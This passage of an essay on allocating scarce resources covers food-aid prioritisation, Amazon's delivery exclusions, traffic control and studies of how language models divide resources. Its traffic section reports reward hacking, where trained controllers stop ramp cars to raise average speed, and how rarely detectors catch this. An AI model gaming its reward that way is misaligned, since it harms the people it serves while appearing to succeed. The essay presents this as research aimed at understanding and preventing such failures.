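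Someone also has to assign a monetary value to suffering. In *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues infer this value from the choices people make between options. Where those options involve money, poor people may appear to value food less because they can't pay as much for it. A planner can avoid this by using the same deprivation cost curve for everybody, much as Dutch planners put the same value on every death.

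### What the World Food Programme's tools optimise

The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, uses a planning tool called Optimus, described in *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021). A user sets goals, such as meeting all nutritional needs, buying 30% of the food locally and delivering within three months. The model finds the cheapest combination of foods, suppliers and transport routes that meets those goals. In Iraq it cut costs by 12% without reducing the nutritional value of the food.

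The objective is to minimize cost, but two assumptions protect people who are expensive to reach. Everyone on the list is fed, and everyone of the same type, such as young children, gets the same food basket. Peters and colleagues write that it would be unethical to feed only people who are conveniently located. When money is short, the World Food Programme (WFP) typically prefers to give everyone a less nutritious basket than to give fewer people a full one.

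In one example from Peters and colleagues, supplying 95% of the required nutrients instead of 100% cuts the cost from $10.8 million to $8.8 million. WFP could use that saving to feed more people. But the nutrition score is a simple average across 11 nutrients, so a basket that fully supplied ten and only 45% of the eleventh would also score 95%. Users can add limits to prevent this, and Peters and colleagues were working with nutritionists on a score that gives more weight to the most serious shortages.

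Optimus takes the number of people to feed in each place as given. Its equal baskets therefore do nothing for anyone left out of that number, just as equal shares of water didn't help hill residents missing from the register. The World Food Programme says its newer SCOUT tool, which works even further from the recipients, plans the supply chain as far as the recipient countries and saved $6.2 million in 2024 and 2025.

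A separate platform, HungerMap Live, helps staff decide which communities to help first. It uses data on rainfall, prices, conflict and nutrition to forecast where hunger will worsen, so that aid can arrive earlier. UN News reports that in Somalia, where 6 million people face hunger and WFP can reach one in ten of those in need, the platform drew attention to Burhakaba district. WFP then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there.

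The places in greatest need may also have the worst data. In the interview *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans* (Mukherjee, 2026), WFP's chief data officer, Magan Naidoo, identified data quality as a challenge. Humanitarian agencies often lack good data from conflict zones and hard-to-reach places, so food may go elsewhere. Allocating vaccines by recorded deaths carries the same risk.

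### The UN's 87 million

After deep funding cuts in 2025, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, adopted what it calls hyper-prioritisation. Its *2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* counts 239 million people in need. Aid organisations aim to help 135 million of them, at a cost of $33 billion, and give immediate priority to 87 million, at a cost of $23 billion.

Helping the priority group costs about $264 per person. The remaining $10 billion would help another 48 million people, at no more than about $208 each. A planner who wanted to reach as many people as possible would start with those 48 million. OCHA instead starts with the priority group, the people in the most danger.

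OCHA defends this choice by citing the principle of impartiality, which requires aid organisations to reach those in the most urgent distress first. In UNDP's *Humanitarian reset*, Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, calls the task "brutal triage", meant to save as many lives as the money allows. Spreading the same sum over everyone in need would leave about $96 per person, which might be too little for someone who is starving.

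Critics object more to how people in need are counted than to how they are prioritised. In an article on allAfrica, the consultant Damian Lilly and Mike Pearson, a funding analyst at the think tank ODI Global, say the logic of prioritising is understandable. But they note that the number of people "in need" fell from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, while hunger and displacement got worse. They attribute part of the fall to new counting methods and argue that the rest came from an arbitrary redefinition under political pressure. Planners set tighter geographical limits and focused on needs caused by shocks such as wars and floods, leaving out needs with longer-term causes.

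Counting fewer people in need makes the same amount of aid look better. The 135 million people whom aid organisations hope to help are 56% of 239 million, but would be only 40% of 339 million. Some of the reduction may be a correction, so the 40% figure could be too pessimistic. Still, people who drop out of the count no longer appear as unmet need, and donors have less reason to ask what happened to them. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the Norwegian Refugee Council asks how the 65 million people dropped from appeals that year will get support.

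Lilly and Pearson also say that planners often set targets according to the funding they expect, because they believe a modest request will raise more money. Lilly and Pearson found no statistical basis for this belief. They want independent experts to check the figures for need before publication, and agencies to report the full need whether or not anyone will fund a response.

Putting the most severe cases first can also displace longer-term work to make people less vulnerable, which Lilly and Pearson warn has been dropped from the plans. A family just below the threshold may then get help only once its condition is worse and treatment is more expensive. WFP's early warnings in Somalia are an attempt to avoid this, but acting on a forecast means spending on people who are not yet the worst off.

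The plans also don't guarantee equal treatment between countries. ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian work, points out that the plans are used to decide whom to help within a crisis, but don't rank one country's crisis against another's. Equally hungry families in two countries can therefore have very different chances of getting food if donors prefer to fund one country's plan.

The shortage is set to continue. WFP planned to help 110 million people in 2026. According to Qazinform's *UN food agency seeks $12 billion to assist 91 million people*, WFP's plan for 2027 covers 91 million, although 266 million faced acute hunger in 2025.

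### Amazon's same-day map

Parcel deliveries rarely determine whether someone eats, but parcel firms' targets can also leave some areas without service. In April 2016 Bloomberg analysed where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its subscription service. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with access. In New York, the service excluded the Bronx.

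In Boston, Amazon left the three ZIP codes of Roxbury out of its same-day delivery area. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston* reports that Roxbury was about 59% Black and that Amazon served every area around it. Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president, said that demographics played no role. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race, and Amazon told Bloomberg that it started with areas that had a high concentration of Prime members. Driving distance to the nearest warehouse was another factor, according to The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery*.

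Customer density and distance both affect delivery cost. Brueck (2016) explains that same-day parcels couldn't go through the postal system, so Amazon had to use its own drivers and local couriers. A driver with many customers on one street spends less time between stops. Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion, though, since drivers were already delivering all around it.

The share of households that subscribe in a neighbourhood depends partly on the service it gets. Suppose a firm offers same-day delivery wherever at least 25% of households subscribe. A neighbourhood at 26% gets the service and rises to 35% because membership is now worth more, while one at 24% doesn't get it and stays at 24%. The gap has grown from two percentage points to 11, so next year's data will seem to confirm the original choice. The Crossman formula had the same fault when it funded hospitals according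 to the beds they already had.

Subscriber numbers also don't measure how useful a delivery is. A Bloomberg article quoted in beSpacific's *Commentary* describes Black neighbourhoods that often lack well-stocked shops, and a Washington customer who relied on deliveries because she had no car. Same-day delivery could save her a long trip, but it might save someone who lives next to a supermarket ten minutes.

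Amazon said that the service was new and would eventually reach every ZIP code in its same-day cities. But *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* (2018) quotes Bloomberg's finding that the company had added 12 cities since February 2016 without filling the gaps in majority-Black areas of its existing ones. WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016) reports that Amazon confirmed an extension to Roxbury a week after Bloomberg's analysis appeared. Amazon later announced extensions to other excluded areas. The speed of the change suggests that cost had not been a serious obstacle, at least once Amazon had to consider bad publicity.

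### Two ZIP codes in Washington

In December 2024 the District of Columbia's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued Amazon over deliveries to ZIP codes 20019 and 20020, two low-income and mostly Black areas. The suit alleges that in mid-2022 Amazon secretly stopped using its own delivery network there and switched to slower outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. About 48,000 residents had Prime memberships, according to Washingtonian (2024). At the full annual price of $139, they would have paid a total of about $6.7 million a year.

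| Share of Prime packages delivered within two days | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | over 72% (both areas) | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | over 72% (both areas) | 24% |
| Whole District | – | 74% |

Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) reports these figures from the attorney general's office. According to them, Amazon had delivered most packages on time the year before the change, so distance is an unlikely reason for it.

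Amazon says it made the change solely to protect its drivers, after targeted acts against them in these areas. It also says that it tells customers at checkout when to expect their orders, and that it offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime there. Driver safety is a much stronger reason than saving money. An employer can't reasonably ask drivers to accept a serious risk of assault so that parcels arrive a day earlier.

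Even so, a restriction on a whole ZIP code makes tens of thousands of people wait because of crimes that very few of them committed. Daytime routes, crews of two or secure pick-up points might have been enough to protect Amazon's drivers, depending on how many attacks took place, when and where. Relying on outside carriers protects drivers overall only if the attackers were looking for Amazon's vans. Otherwise it shifts the danger to postal workers and UPS drivers.

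The suit alleges deception under the District's consumer protection law, as Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon For Failing To Deliver Prime Membership Benefits* explains, so it doesn't depend on settling any of this. In *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the DC Attorney General's office alleges that when customers complained, Amazon's representatives falsely told them the delays were never deliberate. The office wants Amazon to stop the alleged deception, compensate members and pay civil penalties. The case appears to be unresolved, with no reported judgment or settlement.

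### Whether a private firm owes equal service

Everyone pays taxes for a public ambulance service, and it usually has no competitor, so everyone has a claim on it. A shop normally has no duty to serve everyone. Nobody expects a supermarket chain to open in every district, and residents it doesn't serve can spend their money elsewhere. Requiring a firm to serve a whole city or none of it could also backfire, because a firm that would lose money in a fifth of the city might not launch in the city at all.

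Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) quotes one reply, that a firm bringing a service to a city "should offer it to the whole city". Governments already require something like this of many postal services and utilities, usually in return for a monopoly or public support. The case for extending the duty to a parcel firm is stronger where local shops have closed and residents depend on deliveries, but weak for a new service that most people managed without a year earlier.

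A general duty of equal service is therefore hard to defend for same-day parcels, but a firm owes its customers what it sold them. Members in the two Washington ZIP codes paid the same fee as everyone else in the District. If Amazon had told them about the slower service and charged them less, that would have answered the complaint about deception, but a resident without a car would still have waited just as long for a parcel.

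## A traffic controller trained to maximise average speed

A routing program or a funding formula follows steps that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, engineers write only a score, called the reward, and a model learns by trial and error which actions raise it. Nobody chooses the method in advance, so nobody can object to it beforehand. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained models on rewards that differed slightly from the real goal. In one experiment, automated cars stopped on a highway ramp and stayed there because this raised the average speed of the traffic.

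### The merging experiment

Pan and colleagues used a traffic simulator called Flow. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues had introduced it in *Flow* (2017) to study roads shared by automated and human-driven cars, and showed that a small neural network could remove stop-and-go waves in a single lane.

In the merging experiment, a ramp joins a straight main road. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. The trained model controls only the automated cars. It sets each one's acceleration using the positions and speeds of that car and the cars immediately ahead and behind. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed across all cars.

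The researchers trained neural networks of many sizes on the proxy, then scored each on both measures. With small networks, the automated cars merged and slightly slowed the traffic on the main road. With larger networks, the automated cars stopped and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for them. Average commute time also rose because the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

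The change came abruptly at a certain network size, and Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Giving a model of fixed size finer control over acceleration had a similar effect in the traffic simulations. Its proxy score stayed about the same, but its true score fell.

### Why a stopped minority barely lowers the average

Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road and two on the ramp, each with 2 km to go. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) describes a merging road in the same simulator with the same ratio, 2,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the ramp. The speeds below are invented.

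| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the main road | 80 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the ramp cars | 60 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Average speed | 78 km/h | 91 km/h |
| Trip time, main road | 1.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Trip time, ramp | 2 minutes | over 60 minutes |
| Average trip time | 1.5 minutes | over 6.5 minutes |

Stopping the two ramp cars lowers their speed by 60 km/h each and raises the speed of twenty cars on the main road by 20 km/h each. Holding a stopped car for another hour doesn't lower the average any further, because its speed is already zero, but its trip time keeps growing. The drivers on the main road save six minutes in total, and stopping the ramp cars wastes more time than it saves once the two ramp trips take longer than five minutes each.

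At these speeds, stopping the ramp cars raises the average only if they make up less than a quarter of the traffic. If half the cars were on the ramp, stopping them would cut the average from 70 km/h to 50 km/h, so the controller would let them merge.

Average speed gives every car the same weight, as the headcount in the water example did with people. But a utilitarian could defend sending all the water to the city, and not closing the ramp, because closing it increases total travel time. A planner who counts total time might still hold the two ramp cars for a minute while the others pass. This raises the same dispute between the greatest total and equal service, on a much smaller scale.

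Cui and colleagues had already found that a controller could manipulate average speed in Flow by keeping new cars from entering the simulated road, because the measure doesn't count cars that haven't entered. They proposed outflow instead, the number of vehicles leaving the road per hour. Closing the ramp would then reduce the controller's score by up to 200 of 2,200 vehicles an hour. But outflow is still a throughput target, and closing the ramp would raise it too if each merging car held up more than one car on the main road. Cui and colleagues mention minimising the longest delay as a way to prevent this kind of neglect, but their own work aims at efficiency.

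### Three kinds of error in a reward

The stopped cars are an example of reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well on the reward it was given but badly on what its designers wanted. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across four simulators and sorted the faults into three kinds.

| Kind of error | What is wrong with the reward | Traffic example | Did the true score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
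| Misweighting | It includes the right things in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Misweighting | As above | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to express the same idea | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Scope | It covers only some places or times | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

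Scope errors occur in real cities. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a controller can push congestion onto local streets.

Five of the nine rewards led to a lower true score as models grew, and in four of them the fall was sudden. The fourth sudden case was a simulated pandemic, where the reward ignored the political cost of restrictions. The gradual one was a controller that gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Its reward counted only the risk to health, while the true goal was the lowest expected cost, on the grounds that some patients can't afford the safest treatment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a version of the same simulator with health as the true goal and cost as the faulty proxy. Whether a controller counts as hacking its reward can therefore depend on whose goal the researcher treats as the true one.

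Pan and colleagues designed these rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real targets fail. The traffic results also come from small simulated road networks. Real drivers stuck behind a stopped car would call someone, and a highway operator would probably hear about a closed ramp within minutes. A controller that added three minutes to every trip from the ramp would be much harder to detect.

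### Why nobody would see it coming

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true objective. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true scores over 30 simulated runs, once for a model early in its training and once for the model with the highest proxy score. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases. It was lower for the fully trained models but still high, and some of them hacked the reward.

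The merging experiment was the exception, with a negative correlation that would have warned a designer who ran this check. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared the same two quantities at individual moments of traffic under a model of human driving, and found that higher average speed did go with shorter commutes. A highway agency would be more likely to make this second comparison, since its records come from human drivers, and those records would support the choice of average speed.

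Those records contain almost no cars that stop on a ramp indefinitely, because people don't drive like that. The correlation holds for ordinary traffic but is no evidence about traffic that nobody has yet produced, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A small trial would also be falsely reassuring. The small networks merged properly, and because behaviour changed abruptly with size, their results gave little sign of what a larger one would do.

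Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the failure automatically. They gave detectors a trusted model, known to behave acceptably, and had them flag models whose choices of acceleration differed too much from the trusted model's. Seven of the 23 models for the merging task were problematic. A detector that guesses at random ranks a problematic model above an acceptable one 50% of the time. The three detectors they report did so 53%, 55% and 71% of the time. Some did far better on other tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one task.

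### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of the breakdown of this correlation. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving, which in the traffic case is an imitation of human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on such a proxy achieves less of the true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes rewards that were never plausible and sets a clear threshold for failure.

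It also suggests a remedy, which is to raise the proxy score while staying near situations that the base policy reaches. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in the true score:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. The term χ² measures how much the new system's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. It squares the frequency of each one under the new system, divides by its frequency under the base policy, adds up the results and subtracts one. Situations that are rare under the base policy can therefore count heavily. If a controller spends 10% of its time in a situation where human drivers spend 0.01%, that situation alone adds 100. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy score would then have to rise by more than four standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee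 that the true score hadn't fallen.

The researchers trained traffic controllers with and without a penalty based on χ² and scored them on commute time. The figures are medians over five runs.

| Controller | True score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2,280 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57,380 |
| Trained on average speed, with the χ² penalty | −1,150 |
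| Trained on commute time itself | −930 |

Training on average speed alone produced a score 25 times worse than human driving. Training on the same faulty proxy with the penalty produced a score twice as good as human driving and close to the score from training on the real goal. A simpler kind of penalty, which developers commonly use when training language models on human preferences, compares only the actions a system takes in each situation. It did nearly as well on this task, scoring about −1,330.

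The score depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a quarter of the best strength, it fell to about −54,000. At five times the best strength, it was −1,850, still better than human driving, so an engineer who has to guess should guess high. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the strength that gave the best true score, but an operator who relies on a proxy may have no true score to check. The method also takes the base policy as its standard, so if present traffic already keeps people on side roads waiting too long, a controller that stays close to it may do the same.

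### Side roads and pedestrians

No city has reported a closed ramp of this kind, but ordinary traffic signals have a milder version of the problem. When signals are set to move as many vehicles as possible, stopping a busy road for a quiet one rarely helps. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation of five junctions in the German city of Esslingen during an afternoon peak. It compared fixed timings, a method called max-pressure that responds to queues, and a reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS. Those two systems together control over 60,000 junctions, and their exact workings are trade secrets.

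SCOOT and SCATS give more green time to the road whose traffic uses the largest share of its current green time. A road with plenty of green time tends to have some left unused, so the rule keeps any one road from getting too much. Riehl and colleagues then added a penalty that grows exponentially with the total time vehicles facing a red light have waited.

| Signal control | Vehicles served | Median delay, main road | Median delay, side roads | Longest delay |
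|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 7,462 | 318 s | 338 s | 2,677 s |
| Max-pressure | 10,438 | 133 s | 164 s | 1,247 s |
| SCOOT/SCATS type | 12,135 | 115 s | 138 s | 878 s |
| The same, with waiting time added | 12,470 | 98 s | 129 s | 852 s |

With waiting time added, the controller served more vehicles and shortened delays on both kinds of road, so fairness did not reduce efficiency here. The evidence that the change made the two kinds of road more equal is weaker. Riehl and colleagues report that it did, and in one of their comparisons the gap in average delay narrows from six seconds to under two. But the averages in that comparison rise for both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in the overall average from 127 seconds to 114, and the gap in the medians above widens from 22 seconds to 31. The researchers tuned every controller to minimise average delay and tested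 only this road layout.

Learned controllers can neglect quiet roads more severely. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where automated cars decide whether to stop or go. They measured the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stayed above a minute. Under an earlier learned controller with no fairness term, this period lasted 270 to 437 seconds of a 500-second window, depending on how many cars were automated. Islam and Li added a penalty for uneven queues, and it fell to between 140 and 255 seconds. Average waits also fell, by at least 11%.

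Their controller also had new information about possible collisions, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Queue length is itself a proxy for waiting time. A single car that has waited ten minutes on a side road makes a very short queue, and the penalty for it is the same as for a car that has just arrived.

A signal that minimises delay per vehicle gives no weight to pedestrians, much as planners left people out when they counted households or parcels. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that accounts for both pedestrians and vehicles. Both groups can gain when the existing timings are poor. In simulations with twice the normal demand, the controller cut the average wait from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles and from 6 to 2 seconds for pedestrians, compared with fixed signals.

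Once a controller is fairly efficient, reducing one group's delay is more likely to increase another's. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) counts delay per person, so a full bus matters more than a car with only a driver. In a simulation of the morning school run, its method had the lowest average delay per person of those tested, but pedestrians waited 78 seconds on average, compared with 72 under a rival method. Even when each person counts equally, a low average can hide long waits for some people.

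*DeCoR* (2026) addresses this by basing its controller's reward on the worst individual delay, with separate terms for vehicles and pedestrians and exponential penalties for extreme waits. As with deprivation costs in food aid, one very long wait then counts for more than several short ones that add up to the same time, which moves the target towards maximin. The protection still depends on the pedestrian demand data, which *DeCoR* estimated from Wi-Fi logs that may miss people who don't carry a phone, including many young children.

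## Language models asked to share out scarce resources

Every system described so far had a written objective. When an official asks a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude to divide a budget or rank families for housing, there may be none. The model produces an allocation based on its training and the wording of the request. If asked to divide the relief agency's ten truck-hours between the city and the hills, it might allocate them by headcount, equally, or somewhere in between. Without a written objective, an auditor can only infer one from the allocations, as with implied weights.

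### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told 20 models to act as the mayor of a small town and assign tasks to a team of twelve. The tasks were maths problems and factual questions, and the team members were smaller language models of very different ability. Members earned a commission for each task they received, whether or not they solved it, so the researchers measured each member's welfare by the number of tasks received. The mayor began with a table of each member's test scores and saw updated results after every assignment. The researchers ran 63 simulations of about 100 rounds each.

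The researchers measured efficiency as return on investment, the reward for solved tasks divided by the computing cost. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²·x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of tasks member i received, n is the number of members and x̄ is the average. G is 0 if everyone gets the same, and approaches 1 if one member of a large group gets everything. If half the members share all the tasks equally, it is 0.5. The study reports 1 − G as fairness and multiplies it by the return to get a combined score. The table shows seven of the models and three simple rules.

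| Allocator | Rank among models | Fairness (1 − G) | Return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | – | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: whoever has the highest returns | – | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 1 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 5 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
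| Rule: random assignment | – | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 13 | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 16 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 19 | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (August 2025) | 20 | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

(The combined scores differ somewhat from the product of the two columns before them, probably because of averaging across simulations.)

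Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, putting the group's productivity ahead of equality. Every model spread the work less evenly than random assignment did, and GPT-5's distribution was about as unequal as giving all the work to five of the twelve members. But the models did poorly on productivity too. The highest return, 69.5 from Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, was little more than half of what the returns-first rule achieved. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both equality and returns.

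Much of the inequality tracked members' reputations. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each member correlated at 0.88 with the test scores listed at the start, but at only 0.26 with the returns members went on to produce. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Members with impressive scores were often expensive to run, so trusting the scores lost the town money as well as making the allocation less equal. Models that people rate highly in conversation were no better at this, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared first place in a popular ranking of chat quality.

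The instructions asked the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the feedback included the Gini coefficient, so the only part of the objective left unstated was how to balance fairness against efficiency. The town also had nobody in need. Most people accept that a mayor should hire the plumber who does the best work, but would object if the mayor handed out food on the same basis.

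When the researchers limited nine of the models to one sentence of reasoning per assignment, inequality rose in eight. They interpret this as a shift towards efficiency, but returns rose in only five. In the clearest counterexample, Hunyuan-TurboS, the fairness score fell from 0.45 to 0.26, close to that of the returns-first rule, while the return fell by about a third. An agency that shortens a model's answers to save money could therefore change who gets what without changing the allocation instructions.

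### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of a recipient. Each question describes four people, often pirates with a treasure, and ten items that cannot be split. The model learns what each item is worth to it and which items it receives, then says whether its share is acceptable or whether it would like to swap. The models answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 human participants in an earlier study.

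A share is proportional if the person who gets it thinks it is worth at least the value of the whole divided by the number of people sharing. If one of four pirates values the whole treasure at $236, a quarter is $59, so items he values at $73 are a proportional share. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's items. The same pirate might still envy a shipmate whose items he values at $80.

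People and models ranked these standards in the same order, with envy-free allocations first, but the models were much stricter. When people could see everyone's items and were asked whether the share was acceptable, they accepted 86% of the shares that met proportionality or one of two weaker standards. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, accepted 19%. Agreement with individual human answers ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. Terra's agreement was 61%.

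When models could swap, they made more than 80% of the trades that would benefit both sides, compared with under half for people. Many people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

This strictness could do harm. A single generator can't be split between two villages, so whichever goes without it will envy the other. A model negotiating for one village might hold out for an envy-free arrangement, which doesn't exist, and reject a deal its residents would have accepted.

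Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard the models applied depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often compared it with an equal fraction or with other people's shares. When asked about swapping, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the allocation was already envy-free. Replacing the scenario's pirates and treasure with refugees and disaster supplies made little difference. Since the study leaves out need and merit, it doesn't show whether a model would accept a smaller share so that someone worse off could have more.

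### People who ask for help

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 between people appealing for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, using 1.3 million real fundraising campaigns as a guide, and varied the cause of the hardship. Among the tenants facing eviction, one had lost a job because sales were weak, one had quit to look for better work, and one had been fired after missing shifts because of drinking.

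How much people received depended heavily on the cause of their hardship. With five people in a group, an equal share would be $2,000. On average, people whose hardship had an external cause received $469 more than those who had brought it on themselves, and those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Saying that people with a stigmatised cause had started treatment raised their share by $795.

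All three tenants need the same amount for rent, so this pattern violates the equal-need criterion. It also resembles how Western publics judge welfare claimants in surveys, though Lukk warns against treating those surveys as a standard for models to meet. Some philosophers hold that people have a weaker claim when their own choices caused the harm.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested twelve models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families on a choice between two patients who needed the same kidney transplant. One patient had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models held that patient almost exactly as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models typically chose at random, and letting them reason for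 longer tended to strengthen this pattern.

Treating one patient with a rare disease can cost as much as treating hundreds of other patients. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 208 cases, each with two defensible options. When one option represented justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, and most of these choices reflected what the study calls equal distribution.

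The label "equality" is misleading because the study defines it by whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. Refusing one child a $2 million treatment can therefore count as choosing equality. Like the hill residents under the headcount, the child loses out because their care costs so much.

Zhao and colleagues also found that choices depended far more on who was described as making the decision than on which model answered. Models favoured justice when a committee decided, and more often favoured the patient's wishes or welfare when an individual or a medical team did. Part of this pattern comes from the cases themselves, because 324 of the GPT models' 357 responses to cases involving justice concerned committees. This makes the effect of the committee hard to separate from the effect of having justice as an option.

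### Why the results differ

| Study | Who receives | What the models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Workers of unequal ability | Give more to those with better test scores |
| Han and colleagues | The model itself and three others | Reject shares that leave any envy |
| Lukk | People in financial hardship | Give less to those who seem to blame |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Two patients needing one kidney | Draw lots |
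| Zhao and colleagues | Patients with rare diseases | Protect the shared budget |

The recipients' role explains some of the difference. Productivity is relevant when a mayor hires workers, but it is not obviously relevant to a choice between two kidney patients. The model's own role also matters, because a recipient judges one share while a planner has to allocate all of them.

The results on blame are the hardest to reconcile. Money can be split in any proportion, which makes it easy to apply a small penalty for blame, whereas a kidney can't be divided and the kidney study explicitly offered a random draw. The kidney study also told models that one patient would lose out because of a "negative attribute", which directly suggests discrimination. Asking about responsibility first doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the results barely changed when the researchers asked each question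 separately.

No study has varied the recipients, the wording and the type of resource together, so these explanations remain guesses. The most recent model named in this research is GPT-5.6 Terra, and the studies did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which their developers launched or announced in September 2026. More capable models may not be fairer. The largest models in Lukk's study penalised blame more heavily than the smallest, and the strongest reasoners in the pirate study were no closer to human answers.

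### From a test to a benefits office

Choices in an invented town or on a pirate ship may not predict what a model would do in a benefits office, and the evidence partly supports this doubt. Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated moral positions differed from their decisions. Lukk tested for a related gap by presenting the same kind of comparison openly and in disguise.

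In the open version, the appeals in a group were identical except for names that suggested different races or genders. The median model split the money equally every time. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and Lukk balanced the stories across the whole set so that they wouldn't favour any race or gender. Equal splits fell to 2% of groups of appeals for race and 28% for gender, which is unsurprising because different stories can justify different amounts. The average gap is more informative, and it rose from $36 to $121 for race and from $25 to $102 for gender.

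Some of that rise may be noise, because the study averages the absolute size of each model's gap, and random variation in the amounts raises that average even without bias. Still, a model that passes the open test may have learned only to treat people equally when the comparison is obvious. The penalty for blame appeared in both versions and across models, so it is more likely to occur in real use.

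Real case records make a better test than invented stories. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank homeless households using questionnaires from services in St. Louis. The rankings differed between models and between runs of the same model on the same data, and they barely correlated with the scores the services used. Those scores may measure vulnerability poorly, but *Street-Level AI* points out that they at least came out of a political process. There is no comparable explanation for a family's place in the queue if it depends on which run an official used.

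None of these studies observed an agency using a model to make decisions, where staff might overrule it and applicants might learn what to write. The tests can reveal a tendency that an agency should look for, but a good result is weak evidence that the agency's own use would be fair.

### Telling a model to follow need

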